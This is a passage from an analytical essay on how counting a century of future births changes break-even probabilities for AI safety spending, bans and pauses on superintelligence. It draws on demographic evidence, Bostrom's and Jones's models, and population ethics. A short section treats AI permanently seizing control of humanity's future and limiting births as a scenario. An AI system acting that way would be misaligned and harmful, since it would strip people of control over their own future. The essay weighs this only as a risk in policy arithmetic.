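Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. Suppose an event kills 5 billion when 9 billion people are alive, and that another 12 billion would otherwise be born over the following century, or 120 million a year. For extinction, the multiplier would be 21 ÷ 9, or 2.3, which is slightly below the usual 2.5 because the starting population is larger.

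If the 4 billion survivors have children at the same rate per person as before, births fall by five-ninths and 6.7 billion fewer people are born. Adding these lost births to the 5 billion deaths gives the same multiplier as for extinction. The table shows what happens if yearly births instead climb steadily back to their old number.

| Births after the catastrophe | Births lost over 100 years | Multiplier |
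|---|---|---|
| Rate per person never changes | 6.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Back to the old number after 100 years | 3.3 billion | 1.7 |
| Back to the old number after 50 years | 1.7 billion | 1.3 |
| Back to the old number after 30 years | 1.0 billion | 1.2 |

If the population returns to its pre-catastrophe path within the century, the multiplier is about 1. Nearly everyone alive at the end of a century was born during it, so reaching the same population size takes about as many births as it would have without the catastrophe.

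The difference changes the break-even probability for the program that costs 1 percent of world output for ten years. If the program removes half the risk of this catastrophe and each life is worth $2 million, it breaks even at a probability of 0.24 percent, counting only the 5 billion deaths. Adding a century of lost births lowers that to 0.10 percent if birth rates never change, but only to 0.20 percent if births recover in 30 years.

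A quick recovery would be difficult because, immediately after the catastrophe, 4 billion people would need to have children at 2.25 times the old rate to match the old number of births. Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, simulated a similar catastrophe that kills 6 billion people over five years from 2041. They assumed that fertility and death rates would both double afterwards and then decline to their 2013 levels by 2100, assumptions they described as arbitrary. The population in 2100 was 5.1 billion, compared with 10.4 billion without the catastrophe.

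Roughly a third of the population survives in this simulation. With doubled fertility, the survivors at first have about two-thirds as many births as before, and about half as many by 2100, when the population is half its normal size and fertility is back to normal. If births fell by the same proportions in the example with 5 billion deaths, there would be 4 to 6 billion fewer births over the century, and the multiplier would be between 1.8 and 2.2.

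### When extra births seem to cancel deaths

Suppose the survivors have enough children that the century has 3 billion more births than it would have had without the catastrophe. By a head count, the loss is then 2 billion people instead of 5 billion, so the multiplier is 0.4. With 5 billion extra births, there would seem to be no loss.

Many readers will take this as an objection to counting lives. Parents who lose a child and later have another have still lost the first, and later births do nothing for the people who died. One response is to keep the multiplier from falling below 1, so that prevented births add to the loss but extra births cannot reduce it. But this approach requires explaining why births prevented by a catastrophe matter if those added by a baby boom do not.

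### How survivors might respond

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use fertility models to examine whether populations would recover from a catastrophe. They assume that governments already divide their safety budget so that the last dollar spent on each risk protects living people equally well. A donor who cares equally about every generation should then focus on preventing catastrophes with a high "long-term value ratio", which is the share of future lives destroyed divided by the share of current lives destroyed. The ratio is 1 for extinction, which destroys all current and future lives, and below 1 for a catastrophe from which the population recovers.

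In the first of the three models, social norms determine family size. If half the population dies, the survivors have as many children per person as before, and the population stays half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size, so preventing extinction has no special advantage.

The second model follows Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that natural resources limit population. After a catastrophe, there are more land and other resources per person, so people can support more children, and the population grows until it reaches its old limit. This is the only one of the three models in which recovery is certain. Alexandrie and Eden note that it fits modern history badly, because fertility has fallen as people have grown richer. The model could become relevant again if evolution favors people who want large families, or if AI produces so much growth that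 energy or land becomes scarce.

In the third, the Barro-Becker model, parents value their own consumption and having children. A catastrophe that spares factories and machines leaves more of them for each worker, so wages rise. Parents can then afford more children, but time spent raising a child also costs them more in lost pay. With standard values for the model's inputs, the first effect is stronger when the initial loss is below about 13 percent of the population, and the population partly recovers. Above 13 percent, the second effect is stronger, and the population eventually shrinks by a larger share than the catastrophe killed. The ratio is highest for a loss of about 35 percent. Alexandrie and Eden caution that readers should conclude only that some smaller catastrophes could have a ratio above 1.

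A loss of 5 billion out of 9 billion people is well above 13 percent, so in the Barro-Becker model the multiplier for that loss could eventually exceed the one for extinction. But the results describe the population's final level. A generation in the model lasts 25 years, so a 100-year count includes only four generations and might miss much of the later decline.

The number of later births also depends on what else the catastrophe destroys. If a war kills half of all people and destroys half of all factories and machines, each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages and the number of children each person chooses to have stay the same. In a later summary, Alexandrie says that none of the three models predicts a recovery if natural resources also shrink in the same proportion. An engineered virus would leave buildings and machines intact, so its effect on later births depends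 much more on which model is right.

The assumption about governments is doubtful. Chevalier estimates that US asteroid defense implies only about a tenth of the usual value per life, which suggests that governments do not spend equally well on every risk. The dispute also matters less over a short horizon. Extinction can be more than 100 times worse per death than a catastrophe followed by full recovery if people care about the next trillion lives, but it is only about 2.5 times worse if they count just the next century.

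### Births after wars, disasters and epidemics

Some births are lost while a catastrophe is still going on. Vandenbroucke (2013), in *Fertility and Wars*, reports that the French birth rate fell by half during the First World War. France lost about 1.4 million births and about as many soldiers, so counting the births doubles the loss. An article on VoxEU gives German losses of 2 million soldiers and 3.2 million births, which implies a multiplier of 2.6. Official statisticians tentatively estimated that England and Wales lost somewhat over half a million births, close to the number of deaths on active service (*The Registrar-General's Figures*, The Hospital, 1921). European birth rates recovered after the war and often rose above their earlier trend for a while, which made up for some of the lost births.

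The best evidence on how fertility changes after sudden mass death comes from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. *The Effects of Mortality on Fertility* (Nobles, Frankenberg and Thomas, 2014) uses surveys of Indonesian women from before and after the tsunami. In communities with tsunami deaths, where 29 percent of residents died, fertility rose from 2.18 to 2.67 children per woman. In nearby communities without such deaths, it fell from 2.74 to 2.52. The difference between the two changes is 0.71 children per woman. Mothers who had lost a child accounted for only about 13 percent of the increase. Women who had no children before the tsunami also started families sooner where more people had died.

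Even this increase probably did not restore the old number of births. In the affected communities, about a third of women of childbearing age died. If fertility there would otherwise have fallen as it did nearby, the survivors had children at about 1.36 times the expected rate, which, with a third fewer women, gives about 91 percent of the expected births. The data end in 2009, and women who start families earlier may not have more children in total. These communities also had the rest of Indonesia around them, while survivors of a global catastrophe would have no unaffected country to help them.

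Larger losses of life have also led to rebounds in fertility. Nobles and colleagues cite research on Cambodia, where about a quarter of the population died under the Khmer Rouge. Fertility there nearly doubled between 1978 and 1980, rising above its prewar level, and then declined. *Potential Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Future Birth Rate* reports that Finland's birth rate rose markedly soon after a famine in 1866–1868 killed about a tenth of the population.

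Epidemics give less reason to expect a rebound. *Human fertility after a disaster* (Lee, Batyra and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of natural and technological disasters, excluding wars. Of 108 estimated effects on births, 77 were negative and 26 positive, and the main effects reported for disease outbreaks were negative. Thirteen studies measured births at several dates, and only one, on the 1918 influenza in India, found that births fell, rose above their old level and then settled. Most of the measurements began within a year of the disaster, so they provide little evidence about the following decades. *The Long-Lasting Influenza* describes a strong rise in births in Sweden soon after the 1918 pandemic, but the First World War ended at about the same time, and peace may have caused the rise.

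The evidence for a baby boom lasting a few years is much stronger than the evidence for the decades of high fertility that a full recovery would require. For a catastrophe that kills billions, a century multiplier between about 1.5 and 2.3 therefore seems more likely than one close to 1.

### Descendants of people saved by other programs

If preventing extinction gets credit for future births, so should a charity that saves a child who later has children. This affects the earlier comparison between AI safety and global health, which used GiveWell's figure of $4,500 per life saved.

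Suppose the charity saves a small child in Africa, and fertility there falls as the UN expects. If each parent is credited with half of each child, this child might have 1.5 children, 1.7 grandchildren and 1.7 great-grandchildren over roughly the next century. That is about five descendants, or a multiplier of 6 including the child, much higher than the 2.5 for extinction. The average living person is older than this child, and many people have already had all their children.

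When only living people count, the charity's cost is $4,500 per person. Assuming returns ten times lower, Lifland's AI estimate is $3,750, which is less than the charity's cost. Counting a century of births reduces the AI estimate to $1,500, but a multiplier of 6 reduces the charity's cost to $750. Counting future people on both sides can therefore weaken the case for AI safety spending.

However, saving children may lead parents to have fewer. *From the Ground Up* notes that fertility tends to fall as child mortality falls, because parents with fewer children can invest more in each. If parents have one fewer child for every two that the charity saves, its multiplier drops to 3 and its cost rises to $1,500, the same as for AI safety. If they have one fewer for each child saved, the population does not change. Counting heads would then give the charity no credit for saving children's lives,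 which is as hard to accept as the idea that a baby boom cancels 5 billion deaths.

Alexandrie and Eden consider a more extreme version, which combines bed nets, at $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of investment per person saved to keep capital per worker constant. In the Barro-Becker model, this makes the population permanently larger. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, a figure from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, then $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity spending. Alexandrie and Eden do not take the number literally, since the model would have to hold forever. With a 100-year horizon, the $45,000 package costs about $18,000 per person saved or added, so bed nets alone do better.

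None of this changes the calculations that use the value of a statistical life, because taxpayers would otherwise spend most of the money on things that do not save lives. But a government that compares AI safety with other life-saving programs needs a multiplier for each program. A program that mainly protects 75-year-olds would have a multiplier of about 1.

### Survival without control

AI could also permanently take control of humanity's future without killing everyone. The median estimate of 5 percent in the survey by Grace and colleagues covers both this outcome and extinction.

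If people keep having children after losing control, no births are lost. But the loss of control may make later lives worse, and if it is permanent, it affects everyone born afterward. Suppose it reduces the value of every life by a fifth. Over a century, it would then do a fifth as much damage as extinction, and the multiplier would still be 2.5 because current and future lives lose the same fraction of their value.

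The following table converts a combined risk of 5 percent into the probability of extinction that would do the same expected damage.

| Share of the 5 percent that is extinction | Loss of control costs nothing | It costs a fifth of each life's value | It costs half of each life's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The program that costs 20 percent of world output breaks even at 2.9 percent when only living people count, and at 1.2 percent when a century of births also counts. If extinction makes up half of the risk and losing control doesn't reduce the value of each life, the program passes only when those births count. If extinction makes up half of the risk but losing control reduces each life's value by a fifth, the program passes with or without those births. If extinction is only a tenth of the risk and losing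 control doesn't reduce the value of each life, the program fails even with 200 years of births.

The harm from losing control could fall outside the range in the table. People might live comfortably under AI systems that treat them well, or have lives so bad that extinction would be better. The systems might also limit births. If they kept the human population at 100 million, they would prevent almost as many births as extinction would, even if everyone alive lived well.

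## Decisions in which future generations also gain from AI

When governments pay for safety research, today's taxpayers bear the cost. When governments slow or stop AI, the cost is that people get its benefits later or not at all. If later generations lose those benefits too, counting them may not change the break-even probability, because it increases both what a catastrophe would destroy and what people give up to avoid it. With AI, the most valuable benefit may be much longer lives. The effect of counting later generations then depends on whether the alternative to building advanced AI now is building it later or never.

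### Building superintelligence now or never

Bostrom begins with the choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, and considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it everyone alive will die, after another 40 years on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, its medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

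If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This is also the break-even probability of a permanent ban on superintelligence, since a ban would lengthen lives on average only if the risk were higher than that.

Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he leaves the interests of possible future people for later work.

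Adding those interests to his model is straightforward. Without superintelligence, the 8.2 billion people alive have 328 billion life-years ahead of them, and the 12 billion people born over the next century would have 900 billion, at 75 years each. If a successful launch gave all 20.2 billion people 1,400 years, the total would be 28,280 billion. The threshold is then

1 − 1,228 ÷ 28,280 = 96 percent

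The 12 billion people would lose their lives if the launch went wrong but gain more than 1,300 years each if it went well. The threshold falls slightly only because a newborn would lose 75 years of life, compared with 40 for an average living person.

The result is less extreme if the gains are smaller. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years and tries discounting future years at 3 percent. The table adds the next century's births to each case. The discounting applies within each life, so a person born later counts as much as one born sooner.

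| What a successful launch brings | Highest acceptable risk, people alive today | Highest acceptable risk, with 100 years of births |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life for everyone | 97% | 96% |
| The same, discounted at 3 percent a year | 44% | 35% |
| 20 extra years for everyone | 33% | 25% |

In every row the threshold falls by much less than the 2.5-fold reduction that the simple rule would give.

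### Why longer lives make larger risks acceptable

Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), which came before the paper on safety spending. He calculates the highest extinction risk that a planner should accept in return for faster growth and better medicine. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive now and in the future.

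If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk is small. Suppose it raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and the value of an extra dollar falls as quickly as it does in Jones's spending model. The planner should then accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise that to only 7.1 percent, because well-being has an upper limit in this model and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it.

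Longer lives have a much larger effect. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. When extra dollars lose their value even faster, it rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change people's chances of staying alive, so the benefit does not become less valuable as people grow richer.

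Jones also tests what happens when the planner gives the future more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent because later generations would also live longer.

The 91 percent depends on an unusual assumption. Jones keeps the number of births per person constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He gives a simpler example without this feature. The same number of people, N, are born each year, and each lives for L years. If AI doubles the length of every life but causes extinction with probability δ, using it is better when

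(1 − δ) × N × 2L > N × L

N cancels, and the highest acceptable risk is 50 percent however many people are born.

Like Bostrom, Jones does not offer his thresholds as policy. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. He also notes in the paper that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be reduced, and that calculations like his apply once the risk can't be reduced further.

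### Waiting ten years

Under a delay, unlike a ban, most people still get the longer lives. The main losers are those who die during the wait.

Suppose launching now has a 30 percent risk of extinction, and waiting ten years would lower it. Bostrom gives living people a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. At that rate, 22 percent of them, or 1.8 billion people, die within ten years. Write N for the number of people counted, D for the number who die during the wait, p₀ for the risk now and p₁ for the risk after ten years. Waiting is better when

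(1 − p₁) × (N − D) × 1,400 > (1 − p₀) × N × 1,400

The 1,400 cancels, and rearranging gives the required fall in risk:

p₀ − p₁ > (1 − p₀) × D ÷ (N − D)

For people alive today, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 1.8 ÷ 6.4, or about 20 percentage points, so the risk has to fall from 30 to 10 percent for the wait to be worthwhile. Adding 12 billion births raises N to 20.2 billion and leaves D almost unchanged, because hardly any of the added people would die during the wait. The required fall is then 0.7 × 1.8 ÷ 18.4, or about 7 points.

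Safety research would have to reduce the remaining risk by about 10 percent a year under the first figure, but by only 2.6 percent a year under the second.

The formula leaves out the roughly nine years that an average living person would live during the wait. Including them lowers each of the two thresholds by less than a percentage point. The formula also assumes that none of the 1.3 billion people born during the wait die before the launch. If they died at Bostrom's rate, the second threshold would be about half a point higher. The calculation assumes that the timing of a successful launch doesn't affect births over the century, and it ignores other causes of extinction.

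The death rate Bostrom assumes matters more than any of these simplifications. A rate of 1 in 40 per year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. It implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, while the UN projects 64 million for 2026. The UN's projections imply that only about 0.6 billion of the people alive in 2025 will die of ordinary causes by 2035. The last column of the table uses that figure.

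| People counted | Required fall in risk, Bostrom's death rate | Required fall in risk, UN projections |
|---|---|---|
| Alive today | 20 points | 5.5 points |
| Plus 50 years of births | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| Plus 100 years of births | 7 points | 2.1 points |
| Plus 200 years of births | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |

Using realistic death rates makes waiting more attractive by a larger factor than adding a century of births does. But adding the births still reduces the required fall by a factor of at least 2.5 in both columns.

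Unlike in the earlier estimates, measuring the stakes in life-years would not increase this effect. If everyone who reaches the launch can expect another 1,400 years, a newborn no longer has more years ahead than an average living person.

### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch if safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. With m₀ for the death rate before the launch, m₁ for the rate after it and r for the rate at which risk falls, he finds that living people do best if the launch takes place when the remaining risk has fallen to

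(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting does not help them. Adding people not yet born changes the launch point to

s × (m₀ − m₁) ÷ [s × (m₀ + r) + n × r]

where s is the share of today's people who are still alive and n is the number of added people per person alive today, or 1.46 for a century of births. The additional term in the denominator is the safety gain for people who lose nothing by waiting. The table compares Bostrom's results with those from the extended formula.

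| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait, people alive today | Best wait, with 100 years of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Counting the next century changes nothing in the first row, because the deaths caused by waiting outweigh the reduction in risk even with the larger population. In the second row, it turns a brief pause into a long one. In the last row, research removes most of the danger within a few years, so a long wait is unnecessary.

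These waits also depend on the death rate. If we use UN projections instead of a constant rate, the best wait in the second row is nine or ten years when we count only living people, and around 16 years when we also count a century of births.

Bostrom's more elaborate models add discounting, better lives after the launch and an aversion to risking one's lifespan. With medium values for discounting and risk aversion, and life twice as good after the launch, the 8-month wait becomes about a year. Another version assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study a finished system, and then slows down. A pause at that stage improves safety more than an earlier pause of the same length, so he suggests moving quickly toward the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment. Counting later generations would lengthen the pause, but the reason for pausing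 late would remain.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. The pause lowers the yearly extinction risk of running AI from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the cases Houlden tries, it does slightly more harm than good because it postpones economic growth. It helps when extra consumption stays valuable as people grow richer, provided that the planner also discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The model does not include deaths from disease caused by delay, so postponed growth is the only harm from pausing. A separate calculation of the best pause length contained an error, and Houlden's corrected code shows that pausing is worthwhile in more cases than the original table indicated.

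### When the multiplier works in full

The ban and the delay are two cases of one rule. Let n be the number of added people per living person. Let a be the cost to an average added person, as a fraction of the cost to an average living person, and let b be the same fraction for what each would lose in the catastrophe. Then

new break-even probability = old break-even probability × (1 + a × n) ÷ (1 + b × n)

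If people alive today bear the whole cost, a is zero and the formula divides the old figure by the multiplier. If the added people's share of the cost equals their share of the stakes, a equals b and the figure stays the same. The results below assume a century of births and equal stakes for everyone.

| Measure | Cost to an added person, relative to a living person | Break-even probability, relative to the present-only figure |
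|---|---|---|
| Safety program paid for by today's taxpayers | 0 | 41% |
| Ten-year delay | Close to 0 | About 41% |
| Measure that costs an added person half as much | 0.5 | 70% |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | 0.97 | 98% |

A delay belongs near the top of the table only if it is temporary. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including becoming a permanent ban. He suggests that the people with influence over the launch might always be too young and healthy to want it soon. He also lists secret development in less careful countries and rapid, poorly understood progress once the pause ends.

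A delay is harder to justify if it has even a small chance of becoming a permanent ban, which would deprive everyone of the gains from AI. In the ten-year example with a 30 percent risk and Bostrom's death rate, a 5 percent chance of permanence raises the required fall in risk from 20 to 24 percentage points for people alive today, and from 7 to 11 points when a century of births is included. Counting more people does little to offset this increase, since the added people would also lose the gains.

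### Deaths caused by delay

Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) makes the most direct case against delay. Barnett argues that a ten-year delay would let disease and aging kill nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

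Counting the next few generations does not change either judgment. If a ten-year delay would result in a billion deaths and the starting risk is 30 percent, the delay has to lower the risk by about 10 percentage points when only living people count, 3.6 points when a century of births is included, and 2.4 points when two centuries are. A one-point reduction is too small in all three cases. A one-year delay would result in about a tenth as many deaths, so a reduction of less than one point would justify it even if only living people count.

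Counting the added generations can reverse the decision when the reduction in risk falls in between, for example if a decade of delay would lower the risk by 5 points. The next table gives the break-even probability for a ten-year delay that results in a billion deaths. Each of those deaths counts the same as a death or a prevented birth in an extinction.

| People counted | Delay removes all of the risk | Delay removes half of the risk |
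|---|---|---|
| Alive today | 12% | 22% |
| Plus 50 years of births | 7% | 13% |
| Plus 100 years of births | 5% | 9% |
| Plus 200 years of births | 3% | 6% |

On every horizon in the table, someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent should therefore reject a ten-year delay that halves the risk. With the UN-based figure of 0.6 billion deaths, all the thresholds are about 40 percent lower, and the same delay would be worthwhile at a 5 percent risk if two centuries of births were counted. The delay would also lead to fewer deaths if AI medicine took years to reach most patients or could save only some of them.

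Barnett doubts that a delay would achieve cuts of this size, because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that pausing would hardly reduce it. He points out that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, discovered problems and fixed them. AI models have likewise become more reliable through use. A commenter on his post replied that this favors gradual progress, since people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. The comparison is also limited because engineers can learn from a plane crash, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI failure that killed everyone.

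Barnett mainly argues against the claim that preventing extinction outweighs everything else because 10²³ people might live in the future. He says nobody can reliably predict a policy's effects over billions of years, given that experts disagree about the effects of housing policy over twenty or thirty years. This objection is weaker against a century-long count, which needs only a rough forecast of births. With that count's multiplier of 2.5, the deaths of living people also keep considerable weight, as the thresholds in the table show.

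### Care for grandchildren and care for grandparents

Bostrom considers whether people's concern for others changes the best launch date. A grandmother might want a later launch than her own interests suggest, because her grandchildren have time to wait for a safer one. But the grandchildren might want an earlier launch for her sake. Bostrom concludes that these concerns may roughly cancel. He adds that if policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off, the result could shift slightly toward waiting, because older people might receive that weight for having less life left, and the people they care about are mostly younger.

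The argument is plausible when both relatives are alive, but it does not work for a grandchild who will be born in 2045. The grandmother can care now whether that child ever gets to live. The child does not exist yet, so it has no wish for an early launch on the grandmother's behalf that could cancel her concern.

This leaves out the about 7.7 billion people who will be born over the next 60 years, roughly the unborn children and grandchildren of those now alive. In the ten-year example with Bostrom's death rate, giving them full weight and ignoring everyone born later lowers the required fall in risk from 20 points to 9. Most of the effect of a century-long count therefore comes from people's close descendants.

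Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about possible future generations, but his calculations leave out these preferences. In the discussion of the forum version, he agreed that wanting one's children to have happy lives favors a later launch, and repeated that wanting the same for one's parents favors an earlier one. He said a wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside and might never finish.

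### Objections to Bostrom's framework

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's argument about relatives covers only people alive today, so it doesn't address Häggström's concern for future generations. He also doubts that many living people share the preferences in the model. He guesses that an average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey evidence for this, but if he is right, the thresholds are too high even when only people alive today are counted.

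Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. This objection does not depend on the arithmetic, since a launch could raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong if most people had refused the gamble. People not yet born cannot consent, so a consent rule would protect them only if living voters chose to consider them.

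One forum critic argued that any earlier generation that followed the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Counting everyone expected to live in the next 100 years would have restrained such a generation, since a count made in 1926 would have included almost everyone alive today. Another commenter defended the focus on living people, arguing that falling birth rates show how little most people care about having distant descendants. Birth rates are weak evidence of how people feel about extinction, since people can choose to have one child and still care very much whether that child has a future.

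Häggström expected Bostrom to distance himself from the conclusions by saying they followed from one moral perspective, and he thought this an evasion. Bostrom did tell his forum critics that he would not endorse the perspective all things considered, but he defended working out its implications because it could be part of a more plausible mixed view. A simple mixed view might give people born over the next century half as much weight as people alive today. In the ten-year example, waiting would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points using Bostrom's death rate, or about 3 using the UN's projections.

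## Whether people not yet born should count

Choosing between full weight, half weight and no weight for people born over the next century means taking a side in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. Write w for the weight of one prevented birth relative to the death of one living person. For a century of births,

multiplier = 1 + w × 1.46

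because about 1.46 people will be born for each person alive today. Full weight gives the usual 2.5, half weight gives 1.7, and no weight gives 1.

The argument for giving full weight to people not yet born has four premises: extinction would prevent their births, their lives would be good, preventing good lives is a loss, and each such loss is comparable to a death.

### Whether the births would happen and the lives would be good

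An AI catastrophe prevents only those births that would otherwise have taken place, and something else might end humanity first. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, expected births over the century fall from 12 billion to about 11.5 billion, and the multiplier is 2.4. Even a very pessimistic 1 percent a year leaves 7.8 billion births and a multiplier of 1.9. Over thousands of years, a 1 percent yearly risk would remove nearly all of the expected births, so this objection weakens arguments about the distant future far more than it weakens a count of the next few generations.

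Future lives might also be bad. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates what people already alive would lose if humanity went extinct. A commenter doubted that an average year of human life is good at all, and Lewis replied with data from the World Values Survey, an international poll. In its 2014 wave, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of respondents called themselves happy or very happy, although data were missing for many poor countries. Wealth was only weakly related to the answers. More than 80 percent of Zimbabweans said they were happy, compared with 55 percent of Bulgarians.

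A population in which most people are happy may still not be good overall if suffering weighs more than happiness. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, told 278 Americans to assume that the happiness and suffering in a population were mild and equally intense. On average, participants said about 62 percent of the people had to be happy for the population to be good overall. In another study, which paired mild happiness with extreme suffering, the figure was 82 percent. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a study in which researchers asked people whether they would push a button to create a new world. On average, they required a much higher proportion of happy people, roughly 100 for each unhappy one.

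The wording may explain part of this. Stijn Bruers reviewed the work by Caviola and colleagues for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. According to Reinstein's summary, Bruers suggested also asking what share of unhappy people would make a world bad overall. If people require a clear majority before calling a world either good or bad, the answers do not show that they give suffering more weight than happiness.

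The same commenter on Lewis's estimate raised the suffering of animals, tens of billions of which live on farms and far more in the wild. Counting that suffering could make human extinction look like an improvement. Lewis answered that people may reduce the total number of animals by destroying wild habitat, so human extinction could increase animal suffering. He conceded that such estimates might easily have the wrong sign.

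### Whether preventing a good life is a loss

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." John Broome later called the second half the intuition of neutrality. If this intuition is right, extinction would be terrible because it would kill 8.2 billion people, and the 12 billion births it would prevent add nothing to the loss.

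Caviola and colleagues explain how this follows from a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The argument also assumes that an outcome can be better for a person only if that person exists in both of the outcomes compared. A child who is never conceived exists in only one of them, so the child's absence is worse for nobody. This holds however soon the child would have been born, so a strict person-affecting view gives no weight even to a child who would have been conceived next week.

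Broome came to reject the intuition, partly because of a puzzle. A couple can have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a very good life. If adding the child makes the world neither better nor worse in either case, then both outcomes with the child are exactly as good as the outcome without one. That would make them as good as each other, but the very good life is clearly better than the fairly good one.

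A defender can answer that having the child and not having it cannot be ranked, which is different from being equally good. This solves the puzzle but creates another problem. If adding a life cannot be ranked against not adding it, then adding a life and also slightly harming someone else may be impossible to rank too, so the combination may not count as worse despite the harm. The same problem applies to benefits. Preventing extinction saves 8.2 billion people and also allows 12 billion births, and under this version of neutrality the combination may not count as an improvement.

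Johann Frick defends neutrality differently, by comparing a person's well-being to a promise. Anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just so that there will be more kept promises. Likewise, he argues, parents have a reason to give any child they have a good life, but no reason to have a child just so that there will be another good life. Frick also argues that the survival of humanity is valuable in itself. That would raise the stakes of extinction, but by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the number of births in the next 50 or 200 years.

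Most people who find neutrality attractive still think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry. It is a problem for any estimate of extinction risk, because it counts the bad lives that extinction would prevent but not the good ones. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that it is hard to interpret neutrality without giving governments a reason to favor an empty future. Caviola and colleagues note that Frick and others dispute this conclusion.

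A person-affecting view also has difficulty with people who will be born before a catastrophe. Lewis gives the example that setting a bomb with a thousand-year timer seems to wrong the people it will kill, even though none of them exists yet. He suggests counting everyone who will exist whatever we choose. Carl Shulman objected that almost any policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so different individuals will be born. Taken literally, Lewis's suggestion would therefore count almost no one conceived after the decision. To include them, the view has to count numbers of people instead of particular people, which gives up much of what made it person-affecting.

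### Whether the loss is comparable to a death

On the total view, as Lewis sketches it, creating a person who has 50 happy years is exactly as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who already exists. Many people who agree that something is lost when a good life never begins will find this too strong. A woman who dies at 40 loses her plans and the people she loved, and those people grieve for her, whereas a person who was never conceived had no plans, and nobody mourns them except perhaps the couple who wanted a child.

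Defenders of the total view can reply that these differences matter only because of what they do to people's lives, and that the missing life would have contained plans and love of its own. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the missing life would have had value, not that losing that value should count as much as a death. A weight below 1 is consistent with the argument so far.

Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is a well-known objection to the total view. If the total amount of well-being is all that matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of perfectly happy people. Counting a century of births does not require that comparison, because the people born will live roughly as we do, and about as many will be alive at once as now. Someone can therefore count them without accepting the total view in every case.

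The table shows the multiplier under each view. The last row assumes that one birth in ten would lead to a bad life, and that each bad life offsets the benefit of preventing one average death.

| View | 50 years of births | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Half weight for prevented births | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Strict person-affecting view | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
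| Asymmetry, one bad life in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

On the total view, if one in ten future lives were bad, the 100-year figure would fall only from 2.5 to 2.2, because the good lives would still count.

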